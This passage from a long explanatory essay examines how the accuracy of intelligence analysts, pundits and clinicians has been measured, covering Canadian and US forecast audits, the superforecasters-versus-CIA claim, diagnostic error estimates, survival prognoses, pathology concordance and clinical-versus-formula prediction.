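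Mandel and Barnes tested how much the missing forecasts could change the results. When they counted each "could" or "might" as 50%, the average Brier score rose from 0.074 to 0.097, which is still very good. When they instead added the forecasts with unclear outcomes, treating each event as having partly happened, the score rose to 0.090. The second test is lenient, because a 90% forecast adds 0.81 to the total if the event doesn't happen, but only 0.16 if the coder decides that it half happened.

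### What "likely" is worth

The Canadian audit could rely on numbers that the analysts themselves had approved, but most documents contain only words.

Readers can take the same words to mean very different probabilities. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, recounts that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. The Bay of Pigs invasion failed. An auditor who knew about the 30% would give the forecast a Brier score of 0.09, while one who read the phrase as Kennedy did, and settled on 60%, would give it 0.36.

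US intelligence agencies have since adopted scales that divide probabilities into seven levels, each with its own approved terms, but analysts do not always use them. According to Friedman and colleagues, a 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election included such a scale, but none of its key judgments used the terms. They were stated with "high confidence" or "moderate confidence" instead. In principle, confidence describes how sound the basis for a judgment is, not how likely the judgment is to be true, so an auditor has no good way to convert these phrases into probabilities.

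Even official probability terms with fixed meanings lose useful information. Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 numerical forecasts from the Good Judgment Project and rounded them to the few levels that the terms can express. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate than the originals.

Accuracy falls further, and substantially, when readers interpret the terms for themselves, as Mandel and Irwin (2021) found in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, a review of about a decade of Canadian audits. The audit results above measure how well the analysts forecast, but the finished Canadian reports left out the numbers, so the officials who read them may have received something less accurate.

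### The Canadian results

The analysts had a Brier score of 0.074 on the 1,514 forecasts, compared with 0.240 for always quoting the base rate, which gives them a skill score of 0.69. They put the probability on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases.

Experience helped the analysts in Mandel and Barnes's study. When an event that happened was paired with one that did not, senior analysts had given the higher probability to the one that happened about 95% of the time, and junior analysts about 91%. In Tetlock's study, experience made no difference.

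The analysts were also well calibrated, with stated probabilities typically within about 13 percentage points of the actual frequencies. Most of the error was underconfidence, meaning that their probabilities were too close to 50%. They were most underconfident about harder forecasts and those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes think this caution comes from having to defend every judgment to managers and sceptical officials, who are likely to remember a confident mistake.

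These analysts rarely gave probabilities between 40% and 60%, though they could have protected themselves by saying 50% to everything. Trainees seem more prone to hedging this way. *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts* (Manger and van der Weide, 2025) examined 105 assessments from qualification courses for Dutch military analysts and found many 50–50 calls. The 50–50 assessments followed the accepted standards of analysis less closely than successful predictions did.

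The Canadian analysts were consistently underconfident, so a simple rule could correct their forecasts. Mandel and Barnes treated each 75% forecast as 90%, each 90% forecast as certainty, and made matching changes at the low end of the scale. The typical calibration error fell from about 13 points to under 5. They tested the rule on the same forecasts they used to derive it, so it might help less with new ones. They advise other agencies not to copy the rule without first studying their own analysts' records.

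In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes then audited a larger set of 3,622 forecasts, this time translating the verbal terms into numbers. They again found very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence. But they could score only 2,013 of the forecasts, because the other 1,609 (44%) used language that was too imprecise.

If the scorable forecasts in this set were as accurate as those in the first audit, assigning 50% to every unscorable one would raise the average Brier score from 0.074 to about 0.15, which is still far better than the score from always predicting the base rate in the first audit. Mandel and Barnes ran a similar test and found that the analysts would still do much better than various kinds of guessing. Even so, a reader had a good chance of learning nothing definite from any given forecast in these reports.

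### Were the questions easy?

One forecast in the first audit was that two countries were "very unlikely" to decide on an offensive war in the next six months. Wars between states are rare, and an attentive newspaper reader might well have given the same answer. If many of the forecasts were like this one, the excellent scores reflect easy questions more than the analysts' skill.

An uncertainty of 0.240 means either about 40% or about 60% of the predicted events happened, so a forecaster could not have done well by always answering "no". But some of the forecasts were negative, such as that a certain president would not be elected, and these counted as having happened if nothing changed. A rule that always predicted no change might therefore have scored much better than the base rate. In Tetlock's study, rules of this kind slightly outperformed the average expert, so they would be a tougher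 test for the Canadian analysts than guessing.

The underconfidence may also be a sign that the forecasts were easy, because people are typically underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. Mandel and Barnes reply that their analysts were more underconfident on the forecasts that coders had rated harder. Tetlock and Mellers were not persuaded, as they explain in *Judging political judgment* (2014), a commentary on the study. The coders had rated difficulty after the events, when outcomes tend to seem more predictable than they were. They had also called 55% of the forecasts "harder", and Tetlock and Mellers ask what those were harder than. More than half of all the forecasts had a perfect or near-perfect Brier score (0 or 0.01), which suggests that even many of the "harder" ones were quite easy.

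In their follow-up, Mandel and Barnes offered two more replies to the objection that easy questions explained the results. First, the analysts were as accurate on key judgments, the most prominent conclusions in a report, as on everything else. This shows that trivial forecasts weren't inflating the average, although an important question can still be easy. Second, forecasts of 5% or less and 95% or more had worse discrimination than the rest. Analysts presumably reserved these near-certain forecasts for the easiest questions, so they should have had the best discrimination if the objection were right.

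The second argument is stronger, but underconfidence weakens it. Analysts who say 90% when they could safely say 100% will leave many easy questions in the less certain group. The replies make it unlikely that a few obvious forecasts produced the whole result, but they can't show how hard the questions were for anyone else, because only the analysts answered them.

A question's difficulty is also hard to judge from its outcome. Tetlock and Mellers imagine asking whether Chinese and Japanese forces will clash fatally in the East China Sea by a certain date. If no clash occurs, a rater may call the question easy, even if one nervous junior officer could have started a fight. A forecaster who gave a clash a higher probability gets a worse score but may have understood the danger better. They add that an analyst whose only error was missing World War III should not expect public acclaim.

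### Why the Canadian analysts beat Tetlock's experts

The Canadian forecasts differed from those in Tetlock's study far more in discrimination than in calibration. They explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for Tetlock's best forecasters, but their typical calibration error was only 25% smaller.

This pattern suggests that much of the difference comes from the questions. Forecasters can more easily tell what will happen from what won't when the outcome is a few months away, and 96% of the Canadian forecasts concerned the next year, while Tetlock's questions often looked five years ahead or more. Tetlock also chose his questions to avoid obvious answers, while the Canadian analysts wrote whatever they thought officials needed to know. According to Tetlock and Mellers, the best teams in the Good Judgment Project, made up of volunteers without access to secrets,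 achieved Brier scores similar to the analysts' over similar periods.

Working conditions probably explain some of the remaining difference. Tetlock promised his experts anonymity, so a bad forecast had no consequences for them. A manager reviewed each Canadian analyst's forecast, and colleagues and other officials often did too, so it was closer to a team's work than to one person's opinion. Accountability may explain why the analysts were underconfident and Tetlock's experts overconfident, but it seems less likely to explain a nearly fourfold difference in discrimination.

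In the Canadian magazine *Policy Options*, Mandel rejects both the claim that intelligence analysts have won an unambiguous victory and attempts to explain their success away. Tetlock and Mellers agree that neither study shows how well analysts forecast in general.

### American reports and American officials

The American evidence is less favorable and harder to interpret. Lehner and colleagues had readers infer probabilities from two declassified National Intelligence Estimates and eight forecasts published by the private firms Jane's and STRATFOR. Of the 34 events that readers put at about 80%, 28 happened. Across all 144 events, the inferred probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about ten percentage points, mostly toward overconfidence. Lehner and colleagues had expected analysts to have a strong illusion of accuracy, and they acknowledge that their results contradicted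 this.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) describes two further audits. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates and found them very overconfident at first, though they improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner scored 99 forecasts on a range of subjects and found them poorly calibrated overall.

Stastny and Lehner also compared the forecasts with those from a prediction market on the US intelligence community's classified network. According to Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz's *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), participants traded shares in events using points instead of money, and a share's price served as the estimated probability. For example, a price of 0.60 points for a share that would be worth one point if the event happened meant a probability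 of about 60%. Between 2010 and 2020, about 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts.

The 99 forecasts came from 41 reports that the agencies regarded as high-quality work. Stastny and Lehner posted each forecast as a question on the market, and five experienced analysts read the reports and estimated the probabilities they implied. The market's probabilities were on average 30 percentage points away from the outcome (0% or 100%), while the analysts' estimates were 42 points away. The reports seemed to overstate how likely events were. Of 24 events that the analysts' estimates put at around 70%, only eight happened. Traders on the market also had more recent news than the reports contained, but the market was still more accurate when the analysts adjusted their estimates for recent events.

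Mandel, from the Canadian studies, objected that this comparison tested the readers as much as the reports. The readers had made their own forecasts before reading the reports and may have found it hard to put them aside. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022) cites his reanalysis, which calculated each reader's average Brier score for the forecasts they attributed to the reports. These scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 and had a 0.98 correlation with the readers' own accuracy as forecasters. There were only five readers, but such a high correlation makes it hard to judge how good the reports were. Mandel also found that the readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, so the market did not clearly beat individual analysts.

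The questions may have put the reports at a further disadvantage. In an example Stastny and Lehner invented to show their method, a report warns that one group "might seek to confront" another's militia, and the matching question is whether fighting between them will kill at least 100 people within a week before a given date. A reader has to guess what the report implies about an event it never mentions.

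Mandel's objection does not make the reports more useful to the people who rely on them. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the readings differed by 50 points or more. If experienced analysts can disagree that much about what a report predicts, a minister cannot be expected to work out the forecast its authors intended.

The agencies made little use of the market. One person interviewed by Samotin and colleagues estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited it by the time its funding ran out in 2020. Of 25 national security professionals interviewed, 60% named bureaucratic politics as an obstacle to such methods, and 56% named a lack of interest in probability estimates.

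Friedman's own study tested people instead of documents. In it, 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partner countries judged how likely statements were to be true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. They were attending courses at four military education institutions, and nearly everyone on most of the courses took part.

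They were very overconfident. Statements they considered 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything. They could tell more plausible statements from less plausible ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. When they used approved verbal terms instead of numbers, the statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time.

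The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement they were given was true. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such pairs of opposing statements should add up to 100%, but they added up to 110%.

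The testing conditions explain much of the contrast between these overconfident officials and the cautious Canadian analysts. Most of the officials were not intelligence analysts. They answered 30 to 40 questions on many subjects in a quick survey, while the Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew and had colleagues to check their work. Friedman describes the results as a measure of intuition, not of finished analysis. The officials were even more overconfident on questions about the future, so the use of factual questions does not explain their overconfidence.

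Two minutes of reading also improved officials' scores. Those who first read about how overconfident earlier groups had been scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had not (lower is better). Almost all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. A human baseline from officials who had not read this would therefore have been slightly easier for an AI system to beat.

### The claim that superforecasters beat the CIA by 30%

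The well-known claim that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information goes back to a column by David Ignatius in *The Washington Post* on 1 November 2013. Citing a participant in the government's forecasting project, Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepted communications and other secret data.

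The claim spread quickly. Tetlock and Mellers mentioned the column in their 2014 commentary on the Canadian study, qualifying the claim with "reportedly", and a prize-winning essay published by the U.S. Naval Institute quoted the figure. A later article by Mellers and colleagues attributed the figure to a study by Seth Goldstein and his co-authors. Goldstein was a manager at the agency that ran the tournament.

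Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the forecasting company Good Judgment, explain that Goldstein's study covered 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. It compared the market on the classified network with the Good Judgment Project's most accurate way of combining forecasts, which drew on ordinary participants as well as superforecasters. The combined forecasts were 34.7% more accurate than the market's. The study included no group made up only of superforecasters, and it did not compare individuals.

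It also cannot have been the basis of Ignatius's column, because fewer than 20% of its questions had closed when the column appeared. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler suggest that Ignatius may have seen the previous year's results, but they do not know.

Leech and Yagudin, of the research consultancy Arb, argue that the method of combining forecasts may explain much of the gap. The winning algorithm gave more weight to people with a good record, relevant expertise and a promising psychological profile, then pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. The researchers picked it after seeing the results, although several other methods came within 2% of it. The analysts' forecasts were summarised only by a market price, without this weighting or adjustment. The Good Judgment Project's own prediction market did only about as well as the analysts' market.

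| Forecasters | Combined by a market | Combined by the best algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project participants | About level with the analysts' market | 34.7% better than the analysts' market |
| Analysts with classified access | The point of comparison | Unknown |

The first row shows that, among similar people, a better method of combining forecasts greatly improved accuracy. The first column shows that outsiders and analysts were about equally accurate when their forecasts were combined with similar methods. Leech and Yagudin infer that the algorithm would have improved the analysts' forecasts too, which is plausible but untested. They also note that a plain average of the outsiders' forecasts was notably less accurate than the analysts' market.

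Good Judgment has some evidence that the people mattered as well. The following year, it gave superforecasters their own prediction market, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report that the market's accuracy did not differ significantly from the algorithm's. If the algorithm's lead over the analysts' market had carried over to that year, a market of superforecasters would probably have beaten a market of analysts. This is consistent with a statement quoted by AI Impacts that the project's lead over the analysts' market was 25% or 30%, about the same as the superforecasters' lead over the project's own market. But this reasoning combines results from different years and questions.

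The analysts' market may also be a poor measure of what analysts know. One commenter on Leech and Yagudin's article points out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa could have been trading on the price of the rouble, perhaps as a break from work. Markets on classified networks have few traders, which makes their prices less reliable. People also tend to give secret information more weight than public information, so access to secrets may sometimes make forecasts worse.

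The evidence indicates that well-combined forecasts from selected outsiders without access to secret information beat a prediction market of intelligence analysts by about a third. It doesn't show that the average superforecaster would beat the analyst responsible for a country, or that secret information has no value.

### Pundits

Auditing a pundit takes the same four steps as auditing an intelligence report, but each step leaves more to the auditor's judgment. A columnist may write that a government "won't last" without giving a date. If the government falls after two years, the prediction is true if the auditor set a deadline of three years but false if the deadline was twelve months. The auditor usually has no list of approved terms to consult, and no manager has already separated the predictions from explanations, complaints and jokes. Two careful auditors could therefore give the same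 pundit quite different scores.

The samples are also small. The *Expert Prediction Ledger*, an online record compiled under the pseudonym Unmitigated Wisdom, lists 501 predictions by 64 geopolitical analysts. Of these, 461 have been resolved, or about seven per person, with an overall accuracy of 70%. Someone who tossed a coin for seven yes-or-no predictions would have a 23% chance of getting at least five right, so if all 64 analysts had guessed, about fifteen would still score above 70%.

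The overall figure is based on enough predictions to be statistically stable, but it is hard to interpret. It depends on which statements the compiler chose to include, and a pundit can raise it by predicting things that are almost certain to happen. Without a comparison, such as the accuracy of always predicting no change, readers can't tell whether 70% reflects real insight or is worse than that simple rule would achieve.

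## Clinicians checked against outcomes, colleagues and formulas

A diagnosis is usually easier to check than a pundit's prediction, because it names a disease that the patient either has or doesn't have. Researchers have checked doctors against autopsies, medical records and dates of death, tested them on written cases, and compared them with one another and with statistical formulas. The error rates they report run from 0.009% to about 94%. Much of that range comes from which patients or written cases the researchers chose and what they divided the errors by, not from differences in the doctors' skill.

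### Autopsies

*Autopsy Revelation* (Shojania, 2004) describes a 45-year-old man who came to an emergency department with sudden abdominal pain. His mother, who answered the questions for him, said that very similar pain the year before had been diagnosed as kidney stones. The emergency doctor settled on the same diagnosis, gave him painkillers, which helped, and sent him home. His mother found him dead the next morning. The autopsy showed a perforated stomach ulcer.

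Kaveh Shojania and colleagues combined 53 series of autopsies from a 40-year period in *Changes in Rate of Autopsy-Detected Diagnostic Errors Over Time* (2003). A "major error" was a missed diagnosis involving the primary cause of death, and a "class I error" was a major error that had probably also affected the patient's outcome. Across the series, the median rate was 23.5% of autopsies for major errors (range 4.1% to 49.8%) and 9.0% for class I errors (range 0% to 20.7%).

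These are percentages of autopsies, not of deaths, and hospitals now autopsy few of the patients who die. The US autopsy rate outside forensic cases fell from 40–50% to below 6% within about a generation. Doctors often argue that the error rates are inflated because the remaining autopsies are of puzzling cases. Shojania and colleagues tested this by estimating how the error rate changes with the share of deaths that a hospital autopsies. A US hospital that autopsied 5% of deaths, roughly the national average, would find major errors in 24.4% of those autopsies. One that autopsied every death would find them in 8.4%, although this figure is an extrapolation.

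In a hospital with 1,000 deaths a year, these estimates imply that doctors made a major error in 84 of them. If the hospital carried out 50 autopsies, it would find about 12 of the errors and miss the other 72. Choosing cases at random would reveal about four errors, while knowing exactly which diagnoses were wrong would reveal 50, so doctors choose better than chance but far from perfectly. Shojania concludes that clinicians are overconfident in their ability to tell which cases remain unsolved, and cites two studies in which they had little or no ability to predict which autopsies would produce a surprise.

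Selection also makes it hard to tell whether diagnosis is improving. After adjusting for autopsy rates, country and type of patient, the 2003 review estimated that major errors fell by 19.4% per decade and class I errors by 33.4%. But according to Shojania, comparisons within a single hospital over 30 or 40 years have generally shown no change. Both can be true if doctors improved while autopsies became rarer and more concentrated on difficult cases. *Who Is at Risk for Diagnostic Discrepancies?*, a study of 1,800 autopsies in East and West Berlin, did find a decline between 1988 and 2008, but class I discrepancies were still at 10.7% in 2008.

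Measured error rates depend as much on how an error is defined as on which patients are examined. *Comparison of antemortem clinical diagnosis and post-mortem findings* covers an intensive care unit that autopsied 53.3% of the patients who died, which is enough to limit the effect of selection. It reports some discrepancy in 23.1% of cases, a discrepancy about the cause of death in 10.1%, and a class I discrepancy in 2.3%. A missed diagnosis is also not always a mistake. Some diseases look like something else until death, and Shojania notes that a miss may reflect the limits of what doctors can detect in a living patient.

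### Errors found in medical records

Most patients survive their doctor's mistakes, so researchers have to use medical records to estimate the error rate in ordinary care. Singh, Meyer and Thomas (2014), in *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care*, produced the best-known estimate, that diagnostic errors affect 5.08% of US adults a year, or about 12 million people. They defined an error as a doctor's failure to act on available evidence for a correct or timely diagnosis.

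The main data came from a year of primary care visits by 81,483 patients in two large health systems. Reviewers could not read every record, so a computer searched for patients who had been hospitalized unexpectedly, or had come back without an appointment, within 14 days of a visit. Reviewers then read a sample of these records and a sample of the rest, and used the error rate in each sample to estimate the rate in the whole group it came from.

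| What happened within 14 days | Visits in group | Records read | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated errors in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned hospital admission | 1,086 | 674 | 141 | 20.9% | 227 |
| Unscheduled return visit | 14,777 | 669 | 36 | 5.4% | 795 |
| Neither | 193,810 | 614 | 13 | 2.1% | 4,104 |

The estimated errors add up to 5,126, or about 2.4% of visits. Singh and colleagues instead divided the errors by the number of patients, which gives 6.29%. They then multiplied that by 80.5%, the share of US adults who seek outpatient care in a year, to get 5.06%. Two cancer studies supplied the remaining 0.02 percentage points of the 5.08% total.

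The rates in those cancer studies differ the most. In one, doctors had missed or delayed the diagnosis in 127 of 587 cases of lung cancer, or 21.64%. In the other, they had done so for colorectal cancer in 26 of 291,773 patients, or 0.009%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of people who had the disease and the second is a share of everyone who came to a clinic. When Singh and colleagues converted the lung cancer rate into a share of all US adults, they got 0.013%.

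People who repeat the headline estimate tend to misstate its denominator. Westgard, in *Pop Quiz*, a blog post for laboratory professionals, gives it as "about 1 in 20 visits", but the data imply about 1 in 40. Retellings also overstate the harm. Singh and colleagues estimated that half of the errors had the potential for severe harm, and warned that not everyone affected would suffer it. The introduction to *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* (2025) states that nearly half of the errors cause serious harm.

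The estimate of 12 million is also uncertain. Four fifths of the errors behind it belong to the group in which nothing happened within 14 days, and the rate for that group rests on 13 errors in 614 records. From sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 1.1% and 3.6%, which would put the national figure between roughly 3% and 8% of adults. Singh and colleagues think the real number is probably higher than their estimate, since a reviewer can't find an error that left no trace in the record. The estimate could also be too high, because reviewers who know how an illness turned out may see clues that were much less obvious at the time.

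A study of English general practice, *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, picked consultations at random rather than by computer search. Two doctors in each of 21 practices read the notes of 100 consultations. They found a missed diagnostic opportunity in 4.3% of 2,057 consultations, including cases where they thought an error was only possible. Their agreement before discussion had a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most comparable studies found lower agreement, so the reference standard in this kind of research usually depends a good deal on who reads the notes.

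The most heated dispute has been about emergency departments. *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (Newman-Toker, Peterson and colleagues, 2022), a review for a US federal health agency, estimated that 7.4 million of the country's 130 million emergency visits a year, or 5.7%, end in a misdiagnosis, with a plausible range of 5.1 to 10.2 million. It estimated 371,000 cases of serious harm, with a range of 142,000 to 909,000. Emergency medicine organisations responded with a joint letter accusing the report of "misleading, incomplete, and erroneous conclusions" (Springston, *Several Groups ‘Deeply Concerned’ About AHRQ’s ED Diagnostics Report*). The physician Kristen Panthagani disputed the figures in *The Wall Street Journal*, according to Relias Media's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates*.

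The critics' best point is that Newman-Toker and colleagues included 279 studies in their review but extrapolated the national totals from four small ones, all carried out outside the United States. Those studies can show that emergency doctors miss diagnoses, but counting errors in the United States requires data on American patients. Defenders of the review, including the newsletter Patient Safety Solutions in *Diagnostic Errors in the ED* (2023), reply that it never singled out emergency doctors, since it described their error rates as very comparable to those in hospital wards and primary care.

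The 5.7% for emergency care is not directly comparable with Singh's 5.08%, because the first is a share of visits and the second is a share of adults in a year. Per visit, the emergency rate is more than twice the 2.4% in Singh's primary care data and somewhat above the English 4.3%. A higher rate would not be surprising in an emergency department, where doctors see very ill patients they don't know and must work quickly with incomplete information.

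### How long dying patients have left

A survival forecast is easier to check than a diagnosis, because nobody disputes the date of a death. Christakis and Lamont (2000), in *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, followed patients admitted to five Chicago hospice programmes over 130 days in 1996. They telephoned the referring doctors and asked for their best estimate of how long each patient would live; 343 doctors made forecasts for 468 patients. Because the doctors were talking to researchers, they had no reason to soften the answer as they might for a family.

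Christakis and Lamont called a forecast accurate if the patient lived between 0.67 and 1.33 times as long as predicted. If a doctor said 60 days, any death between about day 40 and day 80 counted. Only 20% of forecasts met this test, while 63% were too optimistic and 17% too pessimistic. The result depends on how strict the test is:

| Test of accuracy | Forecasts that passed |
|---|---|
| Within a third of the prediction | 20% |
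| Between half and twice the prediction | 34% |
| Within a month of the predicted date | 42% |

The study's most quoted finding is that doctors overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3. That figure is the average ratio of predicted to actual survival, so a few patients who died almost at once can raise it greatly. If a doctor predicts 90 days and the patient dies after three, the ratio is 30. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* gives a median prediction of 77 days and a median survival of 24, so a more representative factor is about three.

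The doctors' forecasts still contained some information, but their correlation with actual survival was weak, at 0.28. The sample may also make the doctors look more accurate than they were, because Christakis and Lamont had to leave out 117 patients who died before anyone could ask for a forecast, and doctors overestimated survival most for the patients who died soonest.

Some of the optimism may come from attachment. After adjusting for other differences, Christakis and Lamont found that the longer a doctor had known a patient, the more likely the forecast was to be wrong, and that the quarter of doctors with the most experience were the most accurate. The researchers suggest asking an experienced colleague who doesn't know the patient.

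Clinicians did better in later studies that framed the question differently. In *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, a study of 1,833 patients with advanced cancer, doctors and nurses jointly predicted whether each patient had days, weeks or months to live, and they were right 61.9% of the time. Choosing among such broad categories is easier than making a more precise prediction. When doctors predicted death within a week, they were right 77% of the time, but they predicted only 37% of the deaths that occurred that soon.

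In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) asked oncologists for three survival estimates instead of one for each of 102 newly referred patients with incurable cancer: the times that 90%, 50% and 10% of similar patients would outlive. The estimates were well calibrated. For example, 10% of patients died before the time their oncologist had expected 90% to outlive. The patients were at an earlier stage of illness than those in Chicago, with a median survival of 12 months, so the format may not be the only reason for the good calibration. Good calibration also doesn't show that the oncologists could tell which patients would live longest.

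Doctors sometimes underestimate survival too. The systematic review lists 17 studies in which clinicians estimated survival as a length of time. The median forecast ranged from 93 days longer than median survival to 86 days shorter, and about a quarter of the comparisons showed an underestimate. Dividing every doctor's forecast by three, based on the Chicago study alone, would have made the pessimistic forecasts much worse.

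### Hard cases and steady confidence

Written cases let researchers control how difficult the patients are, which they can't do when they wait for real outcomes. In 2013 Meyer and colleagues gave four such cases to 118 general internists recruited from an online community of physicians. Two of the cases were easier and two harder, and earlier research had established the right answers. As in a clinic, the doctors received the information in stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results, and finally a definitive test. At each stage the doctors named up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

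| | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Easier cases | 55.3% | 7.2 |
| Harder cases | 5.8% | 6.4 |

Accuracy was almost 50 percentage points lower on the harder cases, but confidence was less than one point lower on a 10-point scale. If a confidence of 6.4 means a 64% chance of being right, a doctor who reports that confidence on cases that doctors solve 5.8% of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.39, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. Doctors who felt surer asked for fewer additional tests, so those who most needed another test did not always ask for one. Doctors did ask for more reference material on the harder cases, which suggests they noticed some of the difficulty even though their confidence ratings hardly reflected it.

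Hardeep Singh, who worked on both this study and the outpatient estimate, calls the harder cases "extremely hard" in *Bold and Wrong*, an article from the medical insurer CRICO. The overall accuracy figure depends on how many such cases are included. The doctors were right about 31% of the time across all four cases, but the figure would have been about 43% with three easier cases and one harder one. Neither figure measures how often an internist is right at work, where most patients have common illnesses and a doctor who is unsure can order a test, ask a colleague or wait a week.

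The mismatch between confidence and accuracy is more likely to carry over. A review of 77 studies in several specialties found that clinicians' confidence was poorly calibrated to their accuracy, whatever their experience. Doctors also tend to overestimate how likely a disease is. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis before and after Testing* (2021) describes a survey on common diseases and tests in which practitioners did so in every scenario, both before and after the test result. This means they gave too little weight to the base rate.

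### When the reference standard is another doctor

A biopsy result depends on a pathologist's judgement, and pathologists disagree, yet many studies of diagnosis treat the result as the truth. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) compared readings by 115 practising pathologists in eight US states with the verdict of a panel of three internationally recognised specialists. Each pathologist read 60 slides from a set of 240 breast biopsies, and 75.3% of the 6,900 readings matched the panel's verdict.

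| Panel's diagnosis | Share of test slides | Pathologists who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no abnormal cells | 30% | 87% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells, not cancer) | 30% | 48% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the ducts) | 30% | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 10% | 96% |

The overall figure is the average of the last column, weighted by the column before it, and Elmore and colleagues chose those weights. They included many slides with atypia to get precise figures for it, although atypia makes up only 4–10% of breast biopsies in practice. In a later analysis, they adjusted the results to the mix of biopsies that pathologists normally see, and agreement rose to 92.3%, according to The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*. An AI system that agreed with the panel on 85% of ordinary biopsies would therefore be worse than the average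 pathologist, even though 85% is higher than the unadjusted 75.3%.

The adjusted figures are not reassuring for a woman whose pathologist has just diagnosed atypia. In ordinary practice, the panel would confirm only about 38% of such diagnoses and would give a less serious one in 53.6%. The 48% in the table is the chance that a pathologist sees atypia where the panel saw it, whereas the 38% is the chance that the panel agrees once a pathologist has reported it. The second figure is lower because atypia is rare, so even a modest share of benign slides misread as atypia is enough to outnumber the correct diagnoses.

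Working alone, the three specialists were unanimous on 75% of the slides, and they settled the rest in four full-day meetings. Their first readings matched the final diagnosis 90.3% of the time, but they had helped decide that diagnosis, so it isn't fair to expect other pathologists to match the figure. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the other pathologists' do. When they replaced the panel's diagnosis with the participants' most common answer on 17 disputed slides, the results hardly changed.

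Pathologists with more practice agreed with the panel somewhat more often: 80% of the time for those who read at least 20 breast cases a week, and 72% for those who read fewer than five. Unlike the internists in the vignette study, the pathologists also had a fair idea of when their diagnoses were uncertain. They agreed with the panel on 82% of slides where they felt no need for a second opinion and 63% of slides where they wanted one. The study did not allow second opinions, extra slides or special stains, all of which they could request at work, so its baseline probably understates what a pathology department achieves.

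How a panel settles its disagreements can change the score of everyone measured against its answers. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, using photographs of the retina, which doctors grade for damage from diabetes. The grade can depend on microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are easy to overlook. Panels commonly settle disagreements by majority vote or by discussion until everyone agrees, and specialists generally consider discussion the better method. Krause and colleagues compared different methods and their effects on software trained to detect the disease.

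The way a panel reaches its verdict can change which grader scores best against it. Suppose an image contains one microaneurysm, and each of three graders has a 40% chance of noticing it. At least two of them will notice it 35% of the time, so a majority vote misses it in 65% of such images. If they discuss the image, and anyone who has seen the microaneurysm can point it out to the others, the panel finds it 78% of the time. On these images, a fourth grader who never misses a microaneurysm would score 35% against the majority vote and 78% against the discussed verdict, with the same answers. A careless grader who never notices any would score 22% against the discussed verdict but 65% against the majority vote, ranking above the grader who never misses one.

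In a discussion, a senior or stubborn member can talk the others into a mistake. Discussion works best for errors like the one in this example, where everyone can see the evidence once someone points to it. But deciding whether a group of cells counts as atypia means choosing a threshold, and more discussion may just make the group firmer about an arbitrary one.

### Doctors against formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts or formulas make better predictions from the same information. A psychologist predicting whether a patient will recover has test scores, a life history and perhaps an interview. The psychologist can think the case over and form a judgment, which Meehl called the clinical method. Alternatively, a clerk can put the same facts into an equation fitted to the outcomes of earlier patients, which is the mechanical method. Grove, in *Clinical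 versus statistical prediction*, credits Meehl with making this question central to applied psychology and with showing, against many objections, that it was a real question.

The evidence has since favoured the formulas. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' predictions. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33–47% of studies. According to lecture notes from the University of Minnesota, where Grove and Meehl worked, the formula did better in 63 of the studies, the clinicians did better in eight, and the two were about equal in 65.

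The usual summary, that formulas beat experts, overstates how consistently they do. Formulas won more often than experts, but nearly half of the comparisons were ties. In practice a tie favours the formula, because it costs almost nothing to run and an expert's time is expensive.

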